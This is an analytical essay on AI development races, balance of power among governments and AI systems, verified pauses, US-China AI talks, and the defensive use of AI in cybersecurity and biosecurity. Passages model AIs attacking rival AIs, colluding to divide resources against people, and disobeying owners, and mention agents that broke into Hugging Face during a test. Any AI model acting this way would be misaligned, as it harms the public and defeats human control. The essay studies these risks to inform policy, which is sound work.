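At 10 per cent, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a developer does best by matching its rival's choice, whether safe or unsafe. This resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

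The participants' behaviour fits this. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the conditions with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. In analyses they had not planned in advance, a player's unsafe choices were linked to the opponent's previous choice, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first choice. If real developers behave similarly, early conduct may matter a great deal, and a race that starts unsafely could stay unsafe even after everyone has learned how dangerous it is.

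Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and a version of it for three to five players. The models did not all use the same strategy. Some acted unsafely about equally often but reacted quite differently to risk, to their opponents and to being behind. Adding players had no uniform effect, so these results do not support the claim that more rivals make everyone less careful.

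They are also weak evidence against it. Some of the systems could recall the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected earnings, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change what they did. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas the danger in the formal models is shared. The game therefore tests how players respond to competition, but not whether a shared danger would make them cooperate.

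### Longer takeoffs and more rivals

The formal models agree most clearly that a race is more dangerous when coming first brings a larger reward. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with no information and μ at 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero for two teams and from 80 to 60 per cent for five. In Polborn's two-player model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 42 per cent if the market favours the stronger product ten times as strongly. In Gan's model, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to 49 per cent if a head start matters half as much, and rises to 81 per cent if it matters twice as much. Choi and colleagues find more premature launches when the first firm gains a larger advantage. Sharing the benefits of AI more widely would therefore make a race safer in these models, although their assumptions are very different.

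The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn and Gan also imply that a single developer takes fewer risks than two rivals do. The models differ on what happens when more developers join. The risk rises in Gan's calibrated cases and, for a fixed pool of resources, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It falls in Polborn's model, unless the newcomers are more reckless, and can go either way in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for the step from one developer to two, but less so for the larger number of competitors that a slow takeoff might bring.

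Gan also tests the argument more directly by varying the length of the takeoff. He keeps the number of labs at three and the value of a head start fixed, and assumes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent risk however long it lasts. The racing labs then run a 77 per cent risk if a full-speed takeoff would last nine months, and a 66 per cent risk if it would last 36 months. With the same rivals, a slower takeoff is somewhat safer because each month of delay is worth more to the labs, so they race less hard.

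But the number of labs affects the risk more than the length of the takeoff does. Two labs in an 18-month takeoff run a 53 per cent risk, and three labs in a 36-month takeoff run a higher one. A slower takeoff is therefore more dangerous if it brings in a third lab.

With a single lab, the formula for the value of a month gives the same result as the common rule. A lone leader whose takeoff would last nine months at full speed would stretch it to 63 months and run a risk of about 10 per cent. It would then have a slow takeoff without rivals. But a leader that did not believe in the danger, or could not slow down, would face the same 75 per cent risk as three labs racing at full speed.

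## Can rival powers keep one another in check?

The balance-of-power reply to this argument is that additional developers offer protection rather than mainly adding danger. On this view, if several states hold comparable AI, none can dominate the rest, and if one state's system proves faulty, the others' can help contain it. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw similar advantages in a multipolar world.

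Rival powers can keep one another in check only if four conditions hold. The powers must be evenly matched enough that none can defeat another before the other responds. Defence or retaliation must work. The actors must have something to lose, which is true of governments but less so of the small groups covered in the next section. Finally, the AI systems must keep obeying their owners, because a balance between governments would not restrain systems that didn't.

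### How far behind is too far?

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether one powerful AI would eliminate all the others. The first AI to become capable enough tries to disable the second permanently, while the second tries to build a defence that will hold. Let *T* be the time each AI needs to become able to attack or defend, *L* the follower's lag, *A* the time an attack takes to prepare and carry out, and *D* the same for a defence. The leader can attack at time *T* + *A*, and the follower's defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

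*A* < *L* + *D*.

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, the follower survives only if it is less than ten days behind the leader. Based on scores from June 2026, Anthropic was about a week behind OpenAI and would have been ready in time, but Chinese developers, about seven months behind on average, would not have been. If an attack took a year and a defence took three months, a follower seven months behind would still have time to defend itself.

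In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, lags last months while attacks and defences take days, and the leader has at least a 92 per cent chance of being able to win. In another, the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 days and a defence three days, and the leader's chance is about 0.3 per cent. So "comparable" powers can't be defined by a fixed lag in months.

The model describes AIs that act for themselves. A state with nuclear weapons can already retaliate, so an attacker would also have to disable its missiles, which would lengthen *A*. A balance between the United States and China may therefore survive a longer lag than one between two AI systems, unless AI makes missile submarines easy to find or command systems easy to break into.

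*T* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the length of the takeoff has no effect if the lag stays the same. This assumes that an attack succeeds whenever it comes before the defence is ready, however capable each side is. In an example of Bostrom's that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to reach the point where its AI mostly improves itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It finishes three months before its rival reaches the self-improvement point. If both stages took twice as long and the lag stayed at six months, the rival would reach that point just as the leader finished. A slower takeoff therefore helps the balance if winning depends on the gap in ability.

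### When an attack is worth the risk

A leader that could probably win might still hold back. Let *W* be the value to it of a successful attack, *F* of a failed one and *N* of not attacking. If it weighs these by their probabilities, it attacks only if its chance of success is above

(*N* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*).

Suppose the leader values a successful attack at 100, not attacking at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance must be above 60 per cent. Retaliation can thus deter an attack that would probably succeed, provided that it would follow a failed attack and that the leader expects it.

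More rivals make success less likely, because an attacker that wants to dominate must defeat all of them. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance against each, it has a 64 per cent chance against two rivals and 51 per cent against three. In the example with strong retaliation, adding the third rival means the attack is no longer worthwhile. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself and less to attack, so they favour uncertainty about who leads. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can pace themselves only if they soon see each other's progress. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that information usually prevents conflict by helping the parties bargain, but their AIs cannot bargain.

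Even so, they hesitate to recommend more developers. Having more would shorten lags and make it harder for one AI to win, but would also make it harder for people to agree never to build such systems, or to detect and disable dangerous ones.

### Faulty systems and loyal ones

The claim that no single faulty system decides everything also depends on how many safe systems people need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the chance of a good outcome is also 10 per cent. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would share humanity's values and might protect people as part of a coalition, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

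The table compares a single AI with ten that are safe or unsafe independently of one another, under three assumptions about what people need.

| Chance that each AI is safe | Single AI | Ten, if one safe AI is enough | Ten, if people need three | Ten, if all must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 7% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

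Ten AIs are always better than one if a single safe AI can protect everybody, but always worse if a single unsafe AI can cause a catastrophe despite the others. The number matters less if the systems share the same flaws. The authors tentatively prefer a world with several AIs, though they accept that a long war between them could also kill bystanders.

Advanced AIs might also make bargains with one another that harm people. The two philosophers leave bargaining out of their models for reasons taken from the political scientist James Fearon. Rivals have an incentive to misrepresent their strength, and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain if the other would gain by breaking it later. AIs might overcome both problems, for example by inspecting one another's code. That could prevent a war between them, but it could also end the rivalry that was supposed to protect people. If nine of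 ten AIs cared nothing for people, they could divide the world's resources among themselves and leave the tenth with too little to protect anyone.

A government might not notice a deal between its own AI and its rival's, because it would probably rely on its own AI to watch the other. A balance of power therefore cannot replace safety research. Several loyal systems may be able to restrain a disloyal one, but a balance among disloyal systems protects people only as long as those systems fail to cooperate.

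### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that does not require rivals to have equally good AI. If a state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since every state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. The paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

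A state too far behind to defend itself with its own AI could still sabotage a rival's data centres, since damaging a data centre takes much less skill than training a frontier model. But the state would first have to notice the rival's bid for dominance, which would be difficult if the takeoff ran on software alone.

Sabotage also only delays the leader. Nuclear retaliation would destroy much of what an attacker values, but a state whose data centre is hit may still have its researchers, its other chips and a copy of the model. If each successful attack set the leader back three months, a rival seven months behind would need three to catch up. Meanwhile, the leader would be repairing the damage, moving its work to protected sites and perhaps retaliating.

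The motive is also doubtful if, as IAPS argues, a small lead would not bring supremacy, because a state that expected to stay close behind would have little reason to risk a war. The threat is more credible when the leader is pulling far ahead, but by then the leader may also be better able to defend itself.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing. Yet they also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, citing Hendrycks and colleagues. The belief that AI will give its owner control over everyone else makes threats of sabotage credible, but it also gives rivals a reason to carry them out.

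### Striking first

In the polarity model, the follower seldom has reason to attack, because the leader can strike first and because the follower's attack would work only if *A* + *L* were less than *D*. This is reassuring only if states have no weapons besides AI. A state that expects to come second already has hackers and missiles, and its best chance to use them is before the leader finishes.

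Suppose a government values continued independence at 1, a war at 0.4 and domination by its rival at 0. It prefers war if it believes there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the rival will gain dominance and use it. A believable promise from the rival not to use its dominance could lower that estimate. But such a promise is hard to make, because the rival will be stronger later and nobody will be able to enforce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot or will not bind itself in this way.

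A leader that expects sabotage may hide its progress or hurry to finish, and either would make its rival more suspicious. The leader might also attack first to remove the rival's means of sabotage.

A slow takeoff gives a state that is behind in AI more time to gather evidence and negotiate before it has to decide whether to fight. A state that expects a takeoff of only a few weeks might still attack before the takeoff begins, on a guess, because it could be too late to act if it waited for clear evidence.

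But a slow takeoff also gives governments more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose a government reviews its intelligence every three months and has a 2 per cent chance each time of mistaking a rival's ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8 per cent in a one-year takeoff and 55 per cent in a ten-year one. A false alarm need not lead to war, especially if the government can wait three months for more evidence. A slow takeoff therefore makes deterrence more stable only if states use the time to make false alarms less likely and easier to correct. If they just remain armed and suspicious, a slow takeoff prolongs the danger. The balance also has to hold after the takeoff, since several powers will still have advanced AI.

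### The case against racing

Comparable powers don't have to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the view that a state, usually the United States, should hurry to build AGI before its rivals. They identify four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and others are racing or will race.

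They represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Their main objection is that racing increases the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, defined as events that would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. AI might seize power, or whoever controls it might use it to rule the world. A rival might start a preventive war. A series of disruptions might together cause a collapse, or people might gradually hand over control to AI. Since these risks rest on different assumptions, a government that dismisses one still has to consider the others.

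Suppose the added danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. Each state then does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. The two authors accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think a state can influence whether its opponent does. They also doubt that the first state to build AGI would necessarily be able to dominate the others.

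There are also reasons to build AGI quickly. It could cure diseases and raise incomes, and safety researchers may learn more from more capable systems. A government may also consider a rival's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe, in which case the added danger of racing affects its choice much less. The argument against racing is therefore strongest when both governments take the shared danger seriously and neither expects the other to use a lead for conquest.

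### How long a verified pause could last

Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed agreement in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In its Plan A, as *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training runs take place only in audited clusters, and research is transparent.

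Gan's paper tests whether such a pause could last. If one country secretly continues, the other needs time to respond, and the time available shrinks as both install more chips. In his example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. If it starts cheating after a year of honest pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Although the visible gap in ability hasn't changed, the follower catches up faster because it has more computing power by then.

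Gan values cooperation at 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If the other country detects cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat is left with the value of a race. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance *x* of timely detection satisfies

3.2(1 − *x*) + *x* ≤ 2.5,

which means that *x* must be at least 32 per cent. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to reach this figure. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. With Gan's assumed costs, the limit is reached when the response time falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

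| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research, verified by inspectors | 25.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power and no help from the leader's discoveries | never |
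| Equal ability and computing power, where only a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

A five-year pause, as in Plan A, would need better terms than any of these. Such terms would be possible if monitoring became much cheaper in the six years before the pause, or if the agreement also limited the installation of new chips.

The table shows a conflict between maintaining a balance of power and maintaining an agreement. A balance of power is more stable when rivals are close, but *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a pause is usually harder to maintain between close rivals, since each has less time to respond to cheating. Cheaper monitoring can resolve this conflict. If monitoring costs half as much, an agreement becomes possible even with a follower that has as much computing power as the leader.

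The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. He also assumes that a paused country suffers a decisive loss as soon as its rival's AI surpasses its own. In his main example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would still finish its takeoff after the leader. If finishing first is what matters, such cheating would achieve little, and the pause might last much longer.

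Great danger can make an agreement to pause harder to enforce. In Gan's high-risk scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. A country that detected cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

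In the same scenario, a two-year joint pause with safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to complete its takeoff can end the danger from both. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff, the risk after the pause is still 79 per cent. The length of the takeoff hardly affects how long the pause can hold.

### Washington and Beijing

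The two governments are far from an agreement of this kind. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue".

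On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries wanted to prevent misunderstandings. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had set the next round of talks for 27 November.

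The U.S.-China incident channel could make false alarms less dangerous. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government network during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could help, but only if Beijing believed it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

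Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a rule could give leaders time to question a mistaken warning. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An army that thinks speed will decide a battle also has a strong incentive to leave humans out of these decisions.

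Neither the dialogue nor the military understanding limits how fast the two countries develop AI. Trump said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". According to AsiaOne, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and three days before the summit the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

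The effect of these chip restrictions on stability is uncertain. If they slow Chinese research, they give the United States more time to respond to a secret advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that cutting a follower's research speed by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time. But in the polarity model, a longer lag makes it easier for the leader to win. A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind also has more reason to strike first. The restrictions would be less threatening if they came with limits on American development that China could verify, but the two governments have not announced any.

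## Can defence keep up with the spread of capability?

A balance between governments does little to stop a small group with nothing to lose, so protection against such groups must come mostly from defence. The second reply to the argument is that AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers, and the best-resourced defenders get each capability first. A bank can use a frontier model on the day of its release, or earlier if the developer trusts the bank, while a criminal who wants a model without safeguards usually has to wait for an open-weight one. If defenders use that time well, a capability may do little harm once it has spread.

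### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody would attempt them. But she doubts that governments could indefinitely stop the capability from spreading, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

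The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) likewise argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner still favours delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities for a while, because that gives defenders more time.

How useful that time is depends on how long it takes to put a defence in place. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the software industry usually publishes a new flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Suppose a software maker takes the full 90 days to write a patch and its customers take another 45 to install it. The table compares this case with two others, using the 4 to 7 month lag AISI measured in the hacking ability of open-weight models.

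| What needs fixing | Time needed | If the window is 4 months | If the window is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online service that its operator can update | 3 days | Ready almost 4 months early | Ready almost 7 months early |
| Software that customers must update themselves | 135 days | About 2 weeks late | About 11 weeks early |
| Equipment that its owner must replace | 2 years | 20 months late | 17 months late |

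To be ready in time, the owner of the equipment would have to start 17 to 20 months before the capability appeared. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as slower proliferation. If tests show that a capability is coming, defenders can start before any model has it.

Secrecy leaves defenders less time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues point out that government institutes have tested models only before their release, and have had no way to follow what developers use internally. If a developer uses a dangerous system for three months before telling anyone, defenders outside the company lose three months of preparation.

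### When more effort helps the defender

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or survive the attack. People often treat it as a fixed property of a technology, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that it can change as both sides invest more. One of their examples is a search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose the software has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which on average number

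*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

The table shows the result for 100 flaws if both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help the attacker. Once both find more than half of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of those the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while a large enough army can hold the whole front.

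The preparation window improves the defender's position further. If the defender has a model that finds 90 of the 100 flaws while attackers still have one that finds 50, the attackers are left with five. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that automated tools may find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. If next spring's open-weight model finds only what a frontier model found last autumn, a defender that has already fixed those flaws is at little risk from it.

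However, the formula treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose each side finds 90 of 100 flaws at random, but the defender has fixed only 6 per cent of those it found. The attacker then has about 85 usable flaws, not the nine given by the formula. The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If AI helps programmers write much more software, defenders may have to check it faster just to keep the share of unfixed flaws constant.

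Larger investments favour defence only in some kinds of conflict. Suppose an interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying an incoming missile, and the defender fires one at each. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, about 20 missiles get through, and with 1,000 of each, about 200 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with enough interceptors to stop everything. Defence gains from growing investment if full protection at one point stops an attack there and the defender can eventually protect every point. Software comes closer to meeting these conditions than missile defence does, at least for organisations that can install every patch.

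### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Two models released that spring, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019.

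These trends become uncertain at the upper end. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not measure how much harder a task it could manage. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do.

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months, 2.8 in seven months and about 34 in two years. If it doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 8 in two years. An owner that takes two years to replace its equipment therefore has to prepare for much stronger attacks than are possible when it places the order.

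AISI's results from its simulated networks changed even faster. In April 2026, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company with well-protected research systems and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

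In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at AISI's hardened cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every attempt it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

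The test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. No security staff were watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

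The NCSC said, however, that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). It thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks without human help, and it expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

Tests on real products support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The success rate on easy tasks rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium tasks from 15 to 30 per cent.

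Defenders can also use these abilities. If a model can search a network for ways in for $168, a company could run such a search every week for less than $9,000 a year. That would be a small cost for most companies, and the remaining difficulty would be repairing the weaknesses in time.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to open-source security groups, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic said the work was urgent because such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using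 them safely. OpenAI later offered a hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to security professionals in a limited preview, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than by finding them. In open-source software alone, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, according to a passage quoted in skybrian (2026), in *Project Glasswing*.

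Repairs lagged far behind reports. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 281 open-source projects. Only 97 of them, or 6 per cent, had confirmed patches after about six and a half weeks. At that pace, patching the rest would take roughly two more years.

The pace may well have risen afterwards, since many projects had only recently received their reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the figures and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could let outside auditors check its totals without that risk.

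The window for this capability lasted about five months, until the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. A flaw that a partner found in the first week would reach the 90-day limit in early July, leaving users over two months to update before GLM-5.3 was released. A flaw found in late June would reach the limit only in late September, after the release. So early access helped most with flaws that partners found and reported in the first weeks, but the shortage of people to check reports delayed many of those.

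Early access also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations in June, on condition that they met its security requirements. These requirements make the model less likely to leak, but they exclude organisations with poor security, the ones that most need help. The exclusion does less harm when the partners make widely used software, since a small hospital benefits from a patch to its operating system even without access to the model.

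Another advantage for software makers is that they can read their own source code, which attackers often cannot. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and 55 per cent fewer if it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). A company that keeps its source code private can therefore search its software for flaws more thoroughly than an outsider can. Open-source projects lack this advantage, because attackers can read the same code.

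### Who installs the defences

Defenders have to protect every machine because an attacker may need only one. If an organisation has 1,000 devices and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being up to date, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is not. One outdated device may not be enough if the attacker then has to get past other protections. If three further barriers each independently stop 80 per cent of attacks, fewer than 1 per cent get through. But barriers are not independent if the same skill defeats all of them, and the Zero Energy network had several kinds of protection that did not stop the newest models.

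The NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days and to take offline any internet-facing equipment they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of the advice was new. This supports the objection that defenders often don't use the means they already have. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an AI-powered attack.

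Some organisations that could afford better security have little financial reason to buy it. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it 1 million dollars and its customers 10 million. Better security that prevents the attack costs 200,000 dollars a year. The company's own expected loss is 50,000 dollars a year, so it saves money by doing nothing, even though the combined expected loss for the company and its customers is 550,000. Access to a better model doesn't change this unless it makes security much cheaper. A government could change the company's incentives by setting minimum standards, making it liable for its customers' losses or paying part of the cost.

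Public programmes can also be slow. ITPro reports that the British intelligence agency GCHQ is building an AI-powered national defence system that may take five years, roughly nine to 15 times as long as the window AISI measured. Toner suggests faster measures, including training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into widely used security software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

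### Choosing technologies that favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a broader proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*: people should deliberately speed up technologies that make defence easier. He called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include better ventilation against disease, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. He argued that where defence is easy, people can live safely without a powerful authority to protect them, so they don't have to choose between danger and control by a few.

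The proposal is attractive in a world with many developers because nobody has to decide which of them may build advanced AI. But it requires people to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. A respirator is clearly defensive, but a model that finds flaws in software can serve either side. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, improving such a tool helps attackers when both sides find few flaws and helps defenders when both find most of them. Whether to speed up the tool's development therefore depends on how many flaws it finds and how quickly software makers can repair them.

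Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems developers build and who gets them becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it also prevents beneficial uses. They urge governments and others to also pursue adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent. They group adaptation measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

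Better policing of ransom payments might discourage criminals from locking a hospital's computers, patches might keep them out, and tested backups would let the hospital recover. Backups that shorten an outage from ten days to one would remove about nine-tenths of the disruption. They also work against attacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, so a hospital can prepare them before it knows what the next AI model will be able to do. Remedies are much less useful when the harm is irreversible, as in a deadly pandemic.

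### Biological defence

A software maker can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost. Biological defences are mostly physical goods and services that people have to produce and distribute, so the window for preparing them may be too short even if it lasts as many months as the one for software. Toner thought in 2025 that this window had already opened for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests suggested that such help was close. In AISI's tests, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A workable plan is only one part of an attack, though, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices had less alarming results.

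Vaccines show how hard it is for defence to keep up. Researchers published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, about 11 months later. Several governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI have since set a goal of 100 days. If infections double every five days, one infection becomes about a million in that time, or about a thousand if other measures slow the doubling time to ten days. Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would therefore have to be combined with measures that work sooner, and manufacturers would still have to produce the doses.

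Earlier detection is valuable for the same reason. If infections double every five days, health authorities that notice an outbreak 30 days sooner face one sixty-fourth as many infections. Routine testing of wastewater or patients can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, but only if laboratories know what kind of signal to look for, and detection helps only if someone acts on the result.

Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and a respirator prevents 90 per cent of the wearer's infections. If 75 per cent of people wear one, each case causes just under one new case and the outbreak shrinks, but at 60 per cent each case causes about 1.4 and the outbreak grows. As with software, defence becomes much more effective once it covers nearly everyone. Governments can stockpile respirators years ahead, though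 people must be willing to wear them, and a pathogen that does not spread through the air would require other measures.

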